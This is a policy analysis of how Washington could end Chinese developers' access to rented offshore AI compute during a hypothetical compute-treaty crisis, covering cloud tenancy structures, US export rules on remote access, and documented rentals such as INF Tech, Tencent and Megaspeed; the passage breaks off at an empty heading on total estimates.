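# Cutting off a rival state's access to rented cloud compute during a treaty crisis

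## Rented accelerators, compute treaties and the four ways to end access

Training AI models takes enormous amounts of computing power, and many companies rent it. They pay for time on accelerators, the specialised chips used for training, and use them remotely over a network. Some of China's leading developers appear to train their best models this way, on American-designed chips in data centres outside China. These developers could lose access because they don't own the chips, the chips are in other countries, and other governments can give orders to the companies they depend on.

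A cut-off means deliberately ending a customer's access to such rented compute. In the hypothetical case considered here, the United States and China have signed an agreement limiting the computing power each may use for AI. One comes to suspect the other of cheating and wants to stop the other's training runs abroad while the agreement can still be saved.

### How a tenancy works

An accelerator is a chip built to train and run AI models, which mostly involves multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. An ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions very quickly, while an accelerator does thousands of simple calculations at once. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators wired together and running for weeks or months, and their owner must also provide a building, electricity and cooling.

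Renting avoids all of this and gives up little capability. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, judges rented compute more than enough for training frontier models (the most capable of their day), for intelligence analysis and for most commercial uses. Physical possession still matters for autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, which cannot rely on a distant data centre.

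In an invented but ordinary example, a developer in Shanghai wants 2,000 accelerators for six months. Nvidia designs the chips, a contract manufacturer makes them, and a server company builds them into machines. A firm in Singapore buys the machines, largely with borrowed money, and becomes the chip owner. It has no building of its own, so it installs them in a data centre in Malaysia, whose operator supplies space, power and cooling. The chip owner then leases all the machines to a cloud reseller, which adds a login page and a billing system and looks for customers. The Shanghai developer becomes the tenant when it signs with the reseller, perhaps through a subsidiary in a third country. It then uploads its data and starts training. Its engineers never handle the chips and may never learn the data centre's address.

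Many chains are shorter. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own chips, run data centres and sell to tenants directly. A neocloud, a smaller cloud company that mainly rents out accelerators, often owns its chips but leases the building. Every chain has at least one operator, meaning a company that can admit or exclude tenants. The example has two, because the reseller can close the developer's account and the data-centre company can cut the power.

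How US rules treat a tenant depends on its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, and on where that parent has its headquarters, even if the contract names a subsidiary in Singapore or Tokyo.

### Who holds the controls

How easily anyone can interrupt a tenancy depends on who holds the administrator's controls, which are the passwords and consoles used to create and delete accounts, start and stop machines, and wipe disks. Three arrangements are common.

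In a *managed cloud*, the provider runs the login system, the software that divides machines among tenants, the storage and usually the scheduler that assigns jobs to chips. If the provider disables a tenant's account, the jobs stop and the tenant loses access to everything stored there, including its checkpoints, the saved copies of a partly trained model from which training could resume elsewhere.

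With *bare-metal rental*, the tenant gets whole servers and administrator rights to their operating systems, so it can install what it likes, encrypt the disks and lock the provider out of the software. The provider still controls the network switches and usually a small management computer on each server that can turn the machine off or reinstall it remotely. The provider can therefore stop the tenant's work, even if it may know little about what that work is.

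*Colocation* gives the provider the least control. Tan describes the facility as leasing out physical space, power and cooling for other people's servers. The facility controls the doors, the power supply and often the cables, but the servers' owner has the passwords, so the facility has only crude ways to end access. Colocation is not by itself rented compute, since the customer brings its own chips, but a neocloud that colocates its servers will usually rent them to others. The neocloud's tenant then has a managed or bare-metal tenancy inside a colocated one, and the building's operator may not know that the tenant exists.

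Even a provider with full control may know less than a treaty inspector would want. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor their customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means to do so. They know from billing how many chips a customer rents, but without monitoring the workload it is harder to tell whether those chips are training a new model or answering questions with an old one.

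### What a compute cap would limit

A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computing power a state or a developer may use for AI. Negotiators could write one as a limit on the stock of accelerators, or as a limit on the operations that go into any single training run. A simple product connects the two:

*operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time*

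INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Each chip can do roughly 2 × 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. At 40% of that rate, a reasonable figure for a well-run job, the 2,300 chips would do around 1.4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The same job would take about two weeks on the 15,000 chips that the Chinese company Tencent contracted for in Japan.

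Tan considers 2,300 chips enough to fine-tune a frontier model (train an existing one further) but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may well be true of the largest training runs of 2026, but the tenancy's total compute is already above 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A tenancy of this size would matter if a treaty set its cap near that threshold.

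Rented chips abroad complicate any cap because they add to what a party can train on but sit outside its territory. If each side may keep 100,000 accelerators on its own soil, one of them could comply and rent another 30,000 in Southeast Asia. Inspectors could visit every data centre in the country and find nothing wrong, and its developers would still have 130,000 chips. The drafters could count chips by user instead, but then somebody would have to establish who each tenant is and who owns it, in countries that may not have signed the treaty. The chips might even be on the other party's territory, since Chinese companies could also rent from clouds inside the United States. Tan thinks this probably happens, but that the companies prefer third countries, where American agencies have less power to watch them.

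A Chinese company that rents an accelerator in Malaysia gets access to it through several other companies. This makes offshore rentals hard to count but comparatively easy to stop, because some of those companies have good reason to do as the US government asks. Washington has no way to switch off an accelerator that a Chinese company owns in Inner Mongolia, short of sabotage or war.

### The treaty that does not exist

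A treaty crisis here means a period in which one party to a compute agreement suspects or alleges a serious breach and the agreement may collapse. The accusation may be mistaken, or it may be right but impossible to prove in time. If a forbidden training run is under way, every week of argument brings it closer to completion. A cut-off is attractive because it might halt the run while negotiations continue.

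The United States and China have no compute treaty, so a crisis over one cannot yet occur. The two governments discussed AI in 2026 but agreed to much less than a cap on compute.

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. As the meetings ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. The official statements came a day later. China's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists eight items, none of which limits computing power. Under the seventh, on AI, the two sides would set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Separately, their armed forces would conclude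 a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The White House announced the same dialogue and channel, calling the technology "super intelligence", but did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", a term that presumably covers a treaty cap with inspectors. In September, Donald Trump was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026).

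The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI always under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language readout, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). The next day Bessent claimed a firmer result, saying that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that would work. It is also unclear whether the promised November session of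 the dialogue took place. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the session as scheduled for that month.

Trump and Xi settled nothing on chips when they met. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes left open. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had announced new curbs on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in overseas data centres. The rule on remote access took effect on the day of the meeting.

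The incident channel is about the only mechanism in sight for handling a future treaty crisis. One side could use it to pass on an accusation, but the two governments have not agreed what would count as a violation, how anyone would check for one, or what the accuser could do next.

### The four methods

In a crisis, a government could try to end a tenant's access through the account, the contract, the export licence or the chip.

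| Method | Who acts | On what | How fast | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending accounts | The operator, under orders or by choice | The tenant's logins and running jobs | Minutes to hours | Yes, if the operator keeps the tenant's data |
| Terminating contracts | The company that supplies the tenant, or a supplier further up the chain | The right to use the chips | Days to months, depending on notice terms | Only with a new contract, and another customer may have taken the chips |
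| Revoking or withholding chip licences | The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls | Legal permission to supply chips, or to go on using them under set conditions | At once in law; weeks or more in practice | Yes, BIS can license again |
| Disabling chips remotely | The chip designer, or whoever holds the control keys | The chips themselves | Minutes to days, if the mechanism already exists | Yes for a software lock; perhaps not for damaged chips |

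The speeds in the table are rough estimates based on how each method works. They exclude the time needed to make the decision and identify the tenant, and identifying the tenant could easily take longer than any method listed.

How access can be ended also depends on the kind of tenancy. In a managed cloud, suspending an account cuts off access almost completely. In a colocated hall, the building's operator may have no account to suspend, in which case it must either find the company that does or cut power to the racks, which also stops anyone else's work running on them. Ending access through contracts is slow because the terms are long. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, so agreements signed before a treaty could still be in force when it broke down.

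Revoking a licence changes what the companies in the chain may lawfully do, but one of them still has to close the account or cut the power to stop the machine. Remote disabling could work without the operator's help, but only if the designer had built in the means before the crisis began.

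## Why Washington has more of this leverage than Beijing

Each of the four methods is more useful to Washington than to Beijing. A Chinese developer that trains models in Malaysia or Japan uses American-designed chips, and the US government claims authority over those chips wherever they are. Beijing would struggle to find an American training run to interrupt, because there is no public record of a leading American developer renting from a Chinese cloud.

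Washington has more leverage mainly because American companies design the chips that most other countries' data centres use for AI, US export law still applies to those chips abroad, and Chinese companies rent compute that relies on US technology, with almost no renting in the other direction. The size of Amazon, Microsoft and Google matters less. Even if they sold nothing outside the United States, Washington could still threaten the Chinese tenancies in Indonesia and Japan.

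### Hubs, and what a government can do with them

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave this kind of power its usual name in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that economic networks can concentrate power, whereas liberal theorists of globalisation held that networks spread it around and make countries depend on one another. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or data centres, and the ties between them. As it grows, newcomers tend to connect to the nodes with the most ties, because a service with many users is worth more to the next user and because large providers have lower costs. A few nodes become hubs that most of the traffic passes through. Companies build hubs to save money, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it for coercion.

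Farrell and Newman describe two such uses. In the *chokepoint effect*, the government denies a rival access to the hub. In the *panopticon effect*, the government collects information from whatever passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate.

A government needs more than authority over a network's hub to spy through it or cut others off from it. It also needs laws that let it order these actions and an agency able to enforce the orders. Farrell and Newman compare two networks on this point. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries the messages banks use to instruct each other to move money, and some 11,000 institutions used it by 2016. When the United States and its European allies agreed, they could read SWIFT's traffic and shut banks out of it. Washington could use the internet only for surveillance.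 Its intelligence agencies drew enormous amounts of information from American telecoms and technology companies ("This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency). But no agency had the power to make those companies cut other countries off, and several administrations preferred an open network anyway.

Until November 2026, Washington lacked an institution for using its leverage over rented compute, much as it did with the internet. Tan noted in May that BIS could already have attached remote-access conditions to its chip export licences, but had not done so. The rule that took effect on 19 November creates that institution, or at least begins to.

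*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That fits a treaty crisis well, since a cut-off would be meant to buy time for negotiation.

The theory does not apply to every market, and Farrell and Newman give oil as an exception. Oil has so many sellers that controlling one of them does not stop a buyer from going to another. Cloud operators are similarly largely interchangeable. An hour on a Blackwell chip in Malaysia is much the same as an hour on one in Japan, and if one neocloud expels a developer, the developer can try another. But outside China, nearly all these operators get their accelerators from a handful of American designers, so the chokepoint is further up the supply chain, at the chip designers.

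### American firms' share of the cloud market

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to the market-research firm Synergy. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives Synergy's breakdown by provider:

| Provider | Headquarters | Share of world market |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | United States | 26% |
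| Microsoft | United States | 19% |
| Google | United States | 16% |
| Oracle | United States | 4% |
| Alibaba | China | 4% |
| SpaceX/xAI | United States | 3% |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | United States | 2% each |
| Akamai, Databricks, IBM, OpenAI, Snowflake | United States | about 1% each |
| Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Huawei, Tencent | China | about 1% each |
| SAP | Germany | about 1% |

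Adding these up gives American firms nearly four-fifths of the market and Chinese firms about a tenth. The three leaders have 61% between them, compared with 63% a quarter earlier, the sum of the individual shares in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Little of the share Amazon has lost is going to Chinese firms. Google and newer American sellers such as CoreWeave and SpaceX have gained, while Alibaba's share has stayed at about 4% for several years.

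These figures are a poor measure of leverage over AI training. They cover storage, databases and web hosting as well as accelerators. They also count revenue, so Anthropic appears as a cloud provider although it runs its models largely on other companies' machines. They include China's home market, where Chinese providers do most of their business, so those providers' share elsewhere is presumably well below a tenth.

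Washington can give orders directly to the companies that make up the American share. The Information has reported that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure offered Chinese companies, including AI start-ups, the use of Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. To end such a tenancy, US officials would deal with a company headquartered in their own country. But the same report described a sector of smaller clouds, many of them European or Asian, that also sell to Chinese customers. The best-documented tenancies, INF Tech's in Indonesia and Tencent's in Japan, are with clouds of this kind.

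Export law has been weakest inside the United States. Tan explains that selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS has had few tools for restricting remote access to American data centres. The Remote Access Security Act, which would change this, had passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate when Tan wrote.

### How US law follows a chip abroad

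Nvidia designs its accelerators in the United States, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. Because Nvidia is based there, Washington can forbid it to sell to a given customer. That power alone would end at delivery, so a Singaporean firm that had already bought its machines could lease them to anyone.

The *foreign direct product rule* carries the control further. It is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US export rules that BIS enforces. Under it, a product made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is. One version of the rule covers advanced computing chips. For a Blackwell chip in Malaysia, the reasoning goes like this:

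1. The factory in Taiwan makes the chip with American technology, so the chip is subject to the EAR even if it has never been in the United States.
2. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a "reexport". Giving it a new user or a new use within one country is an "in-country transfer". BIS can require a licence for either.
3. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required one when the party making the transfer knows that a data centre will use the chips to give Chinese-headquartered companies a significant volume of computing power. A few hundred Blackwell chips are enough to reach the threshold.
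4. If a data centre starts serving such companies only after it has received the chips, its owner or operator must get the licence, whoever arranged the original sale.

The last two steps come from the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

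*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, identifies two features that widen the reach of US export rules. BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era licensing scheme it had never enforced, but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Operators also cannot escape the rules by building the chips into a larger foreign-made machine, because the exemption that normally covers foreign products with only a little American content is not available here.

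The ultimate-parent test is older than the November rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has applied it to chip sales since November 2023. BIS (2026) confirmed this in guidance on 31 May and told legitimate data-centre operators that they did not yet have to stop using installed chips. The way round the test for a Chinese developer was to rent chips from a company without a Chinese parent.

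Chip design and legal jurisdiction are separate sources of power. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment or software, so the foreign direct product rule could cover a powerful chip designed in Seoul, or even in Shenzhen. If Nvidia lost its lead, Washington would keep its legal claim but lose much of its ability to make foreign operators obey, because BIS has no police in Malaysia and relies heavily on what it can withhold. Under the November rule, data centres that already serve Chinese companies and do not get a licence may "face future export restrictions". An operator that hopes to install Nvidia's next generation of chips will take that threat seriously, but less so if it can buy comparable chips elsewhere.

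Beijing could write a similar rule for Chinese accelerators, but foreign data centres have too few of them for the rule to matter much. Beijing's strongest levers, such as rare earths, are outside computing.

### Who rents from whom

Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, according to reporting that Tan cites. Evidence of American developers renting from Chinese clouds is much harder to find. *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026) describes Chinese clouds winning business abroad but names no American AI company as a customer. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, which would have reason to boast of one. An analyst whom Ma interviewed says that the providers have mainly served Chinese businesses overseas and are now competing for local companies as well. Caixin Global's *Alibaba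 Cloud Goes Global With $52 Billion Bet on AI and Infrastructure* (2025) gives a similar picture, discussing companies such as GAC, a Chinese carmaker that plans to enter more than 100 countries and regions, and the appliance maker Midea.

American developers could be renting from Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei without it being reported, because cloud contracts are often confidential. But they would have little reason to. The best accelerators are on sale in the United States, and Chinese providers, as Tan notes, have a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips to send abroad. A leading American laboratory would also have to put its most valuable models on machines belonging to a company that answers to Beijing. Several of these laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, now sell computing services themselves, which is why they appear in Synergy's figures.

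Foreign developers rely on Chinese AI models, but this gives Beijing limited leverage because some of these models are open. On OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to many AI models, Chinese models handled nearly 61.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in one week of September 2026, according to figures that Ma cites. Alibaba keeps its Qwen models open, hoping to make them the "Android of the AI era", as TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reports. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it on American servers, even if Beijing stops new releases.

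### What Washington can see

The panopticon effect applies to rented compute too. Tan points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. If a Chinese laboratory rented from Microsoft, US agencies might learn how much computing power it was using and perhaps for what purpose.

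Washington can also use licensing to find out who is renting compute. Under a January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to list remote users who are in China or a few other countries, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The November rule also requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

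In a dispute over a compute cap, this information could be as useful as the power to cut off access, because an accusation of cheating needs evidence. But surveillance law works best on American providers, and Chinese tenants seem to avoid American data centres partly for that reason. Cutting off access would also leave Washington with less information, because a developer that loses its offshore chips will probably carry on with whatever it can find inside China, where BIS cannot ask an operator for a list of users.

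### Alibaba's expansion abroad

If power comes from hubs, Beijing might hope Chinese companies will build some. According to TechNode, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects only five or six cloud platforms to dominate the world market and wants Alibaba to be one of them. In 2025 the company was already spending 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years on AI infrastructure, and Wu promised to spend more.

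Alibaba's overseas network has grown. Cloud companies measure their networks in regions, the areas they serve, and availability zones, the separate groups of data centres within a region. South China Morning Post's *Alibaba CEO doubles down on unified global cloud network* counted 87 zones in 29 regions, and Data Centre Magazine's more recent *Top 10* lists 105 in 32. In September 2026 Alibaba announced its first cloud regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands, all due within a year, and more capacity in Malaysia, Germany, France and the United Arab Emirates.

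Alibaba also set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032. That would power about ten million accelerators at roughly two kilowatts each, including their share of the server and cooling. The comparison overstates Alibaba's position, because the target includes data centres in China and much ordinary computing. Ma cites a Citigroup estimate that capacity on this scale could support about $160 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers by fiscal 2033. Amazon's cloud business already has annualised revenue of $184 billion, according to Haranas.

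Some of the planned data centres have also been slow to open. Alibaba Cloud (2025) announced a first data centre in the Netherlands in September 2025, but the 2026 list again presents the country as new. Others opened quickly. Dubai Media Office's *Alibaba Cloud launches second data center in Dubai* (2025) reports an opening only weeks after the 2025 plan.

This expansion would give Beijing some power over third countries. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work, so Beijing could probably access information on Alibaba's servers in Dubai, and it could press the company to drop a customer. A Malaysian retailer that ran its ordering system on Alibaba Cloud might face a few weeks of serious disruption, but it could then move to Amazon, Google or a local provider. Alibaba would be a chokepoint only if its customers could not get the same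 services elsewhere, and for most cloud services they can.

Beijing's position is weaker still in AI computing. The ultimate-parent test applies to Alibaba's foreign subsidiaries, so Alibaba needs a US licence to buy advanced American accelerators for its own data centres in Malaysia or Germany. Alibaba also designs accelerators, but the cluster of 10,000 of them that it switched on in early 2026 is in Guangdong, in China.

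Other Chinese clouds are expanding abroad through local partners, who would keep some control. ByteDance's cloud business, BytePlus, plans to serve Saudi customers from data centres belonging to Mobily, a Saudi telecoms operator, which would presumably still control the buildings and the power. Tencent's recent agreement with a Saudi technology firm is only a memorandum of understanding. Huawei may become the most important of these because it makes its own accelerators. It planned to start selling its AI Cluster Service overseas on 30 November 2026, though the shortage of Chinese chips will limit how much it can offer.

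Chinese clouds probably matter more as an alternative for customers who lose access elsewhere than as a way for Beijing to pressure other countries. If Malaysia or Turkey could get enough computing power from Chinese companies using Chinese chips, an American threat to withhold chips would carry less weight there. A Chinese developer expelled from a Japanese neocloud could also rent from a Chinese cloud instead. Farrell and Newman mention a similar case from before the First World War, when Germany responded to Britain's dominance of the world's submarine telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless.

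### Where the leverage runs out

Washington's control over Asian operators is indirect. A data-centre company in Malaysia is subject first to Malaysian law, and the Malaysian government may well resent an American agency deciding whom the company can serve. Tan expects host countries to object because they would lose revenue and business relationships. BIS appears to expect objections too. It warns in the November rule that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the US export-control system. These threats suggest that BIS cannot shut off the tenancies by itself.

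Farrell and Newman stress that governments have to work together when the hubs are in several jurisdictions. They also report Drezner's view that the United States would most plausibly lose this kind of power if its allies defected, because they are best able to build alternatives. In computing that danger looks fairly distant, since neither Europe nor Japan has a company that could replace Nvidia soon. But Washington still needs its allies' cooperation. Japan's data centres, for example, have Chinese tenants, and a cut-off there would go much faster with Tokyo's help.

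The leverage also will not last indefinitely. Farrell and Newman argue that countries stay in a network only while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that each use of a chokepoint gives the target a reason to leave. When Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, Beijing began seriously rethinking its reliance on foreign chips. Tan similarly argues that the United States can use cloud controls only once, so using them early could sacrifice future leverage for a small immediate gain.

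The November rule may already have reduced Washington's leverage. If BIS refuses most licences and operators comply, far fewer Chinese developers will be training on rented chips abroad by the time any compute treaty exists, so Washington will have little access left to cut off. If BIS grants licences instead, the developers will keep renting, and Washington will still be able to withdraw permission. BIS has said it will judge applications case by case, so either outcome is possible.

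## Finding out what the rival rents and who controls it

To cut off a rival's rented compute, a government needs a list of the rival's cloud tenancies. Without one, an order to end "Chinese training runs in Malaysia" would leave every operator in Malaysia guessing whether it applied to them. American intelligence agencies presumably keep such a list. Public sources suggest that it is hard to compile, because they name only a handful of tenancies, which make up a small part of the computing power that analysts think Chinese companies rent.

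### Seven questions about each tenancy

A usable entry on the list would answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. *Who is the tenant?* The name on the contract may belong to a subsidiary or an intermediary, and the data centre may know only the reseller.
2. *Who is its ultimate parent?* The November 2026 rule depends on this, as would any treaty that counted chips by user.
3. *How many chips does it use, and of what kind?* A few dozen would hardly matter to a compute cap, and one Blackwell chip does about as much work as two and a half of Nvidia's older H100s.
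4. *Where are the chips?* The address determines whose police can enter the building. It also lets an outsider check whether the site has enough electricity for the chips supposedly there.
5. *Who owns them?* The owner loses the rent if the tenancy ends, and often has a loan to repay.
6. *Who holds administrator access?* That company can stop one tenant without stopping its neighbours.
7. *Which government can compel the operator?* Often more than one can, and they may disagree.

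To decide whether a tenancy is worth stopping, a government needs to know who the tenant is and how much compute it rents. It also needs to know where the chips are and who owns and controls them, because those facts determine how to stop it. Journalists have been best at finding out who bought the chips and who uses them. It is much harder to learn from outside who has administrator access, since that depends on contracts that few people see.

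### The rentals on the public record

| Tenant | Chips | Place | Company renting them out | Governments with direct authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | About 2,300 Blackwells | Indonesia | Indosat | Indonesia |
| Tencent | A large part of 15,000 Blackwells | Osaka, perhaps also Sydney | Datasection | Japan, perhaps Australia |
| Tencent | 6,000 Blackwells (GB300 model) | Indonesia | Nscale | Britain, Indonesia |
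| Alibaba | An unknown share of at least 136,000 Nvidia chips | Southeast Asia | Megaspeed | Singapore, Malaysia and possibly others |

The Wall Street Journal traced INF Tech's chips through most of the supply chain. According to PC Gamer's account of the investigation, Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker. Aivres sold 32 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million, and Indosat bought them only after it had found its customer in Shanghai. Racks of this type hold 72 chips each, for a total of 2,304, which matches the Journal's figure. Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged military supercomputing work, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Lawyers nevertheless considered the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware.

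PC Gamer also wrote that the chips had "made their way to China", but they are in Indonesia and only the use of them went to Shanghai. This mistake is easy to make and would matter in a crisis, because an official who believed the chips were in China would look for smugglers instead of taking the useful step of calling Indosat.

Tencent's rental from Datasection is larger and less certain. Datasection, a Tokyo company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024, announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka and Sydney but described the user only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Barron's named Tencent after a source learned of the link through business dealings in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would not confirm it: "I don't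 say yes; I don't say no," Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying.

The Financial Times also named Tencent, citing people familiar with the matter. In a passage reproduced by Wccftech, it put the contracts at more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of the 15,000 chips, with a third party between Tencent and Datasection. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan attributes all 15,000 to Tencent, which is more than that wording supports. The chips' location is also slightly unclear. Benzinga (2025) puts them near Osaka, but if Tencent also uses some in Sydney, a cut-off would need help from Australia as well as Japan.

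Another tenancy became public only around 1 December 2026, after the November rule took effect. Nscale, a British neocloud, has about $3 billion in leases with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Under one lease, Tencent is to use 6,000 chips in Indonesia. The chips are American, the operator British, the building Indonesian and the tenant Chinese, so at least three governments besides Beijing could claim a say in the lease.

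Alibaba's and ByteDance's rentals are harder to trace, and a chip count for either company is difficult to find. Their training abroad usually takes place in Singapore and Malaysia, and TechSpot describes offshore clusters of Nvidia chips from the H100 and A100 families. Some of their suppliers are also unexpected. The Emirati company Damac, for example, has reportedly provided Nvidia computing infrastructure to Alibaba, according to 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*.

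Watching network traffic would not necessarily reveal a tenancy, because a tenant can carry its data in on hard drives instead of making a large upload from home. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026) describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. They were taking 80 terabytes to a data centre where their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips.

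Any list would also go out of date quickly. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that in early November 2026 Chinese AI companies were rushing to secure Nvidia capacity before Washington tightened its rules. By 20 November, Huxiu had reported that Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, had given up a $150 million lease in Indonesia. A list from October would have missed the new rentals, and one from early November might have included Moonshot's lease after it had ended.

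### Megaspeed

All seven answers can be in dispute, as the case of Megaspeed shows. The company, which is registered in Singapore, has bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

Megaspeed's ultimate ownership is unclear. Kondi (2026) used corporate records in *Covert Compute*, an investigation for the research group C4ADS, to trace what she calls a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. New York Times reporters who visited the company's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees, who told them that most of the directors were based in China. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, which makes it look almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. US officials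 suspect one of Megaspeed's senior executives of spying for China.

If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is Chinese, the company needed a US licence for any advanced chips it bought after November 2023. Washington could then treat the matter as an ordinary export violation, without invoking a treaty. If the parent is Singaporean, Alibaba is just a large customer.

Outsiders have also been unsure where Megaspeed's chips are. The company had reportedly imported at least 136,000 by November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia listed as visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had found "substantially" all the chips after visiting more of Megaspeed's warehouses. Megaspeed categorically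 denies smuggling.

The appropriate response depends on where the chips are. Chips in a Malaysian data centre can train a model, but the operator can shut them off. Chips stored in a warehouse aren't computing anything. Chips in China would add to the stock that a treaty limits, and no foreign operator could shut them off.

Comparing chips with electricity use is one of the easier ways to test such claims. Grunewald mentions OBON, a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. These would have needed more than 100 megawatts, in a country whose data centres have a total capacity of only a few hundred megawatts. An inspector could look for a site using that much power without knowing who owned the company.

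### The review of August 2026

In August 2026 the enforcement arm of BIS began to examine how Chinese AI companies reach Nvidia chips abroad. Bloomberg broke the story, and *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it. Officials were compiling one list of countries where black markets moved restricted chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely. The second list was an unusual task for an enforcement office because remote use was legal.

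Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July prompted the review. The model scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining banned chips illegally and of using chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The review started a few days after the accusation, which the official had not coordinated with the Commerce Department.

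Washington can use a list of countries to work out which governments to call, but not to identify an operator, much less an account to close. BIS may have gone further in private, but it had little power to demand answers, because its authority centred on the movement of physical goods and it was unclear whether it could police cloud contracts at all. The review may have influenced the November rule, which adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS cited the risk of diversion for all five.

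### Estimates of the total

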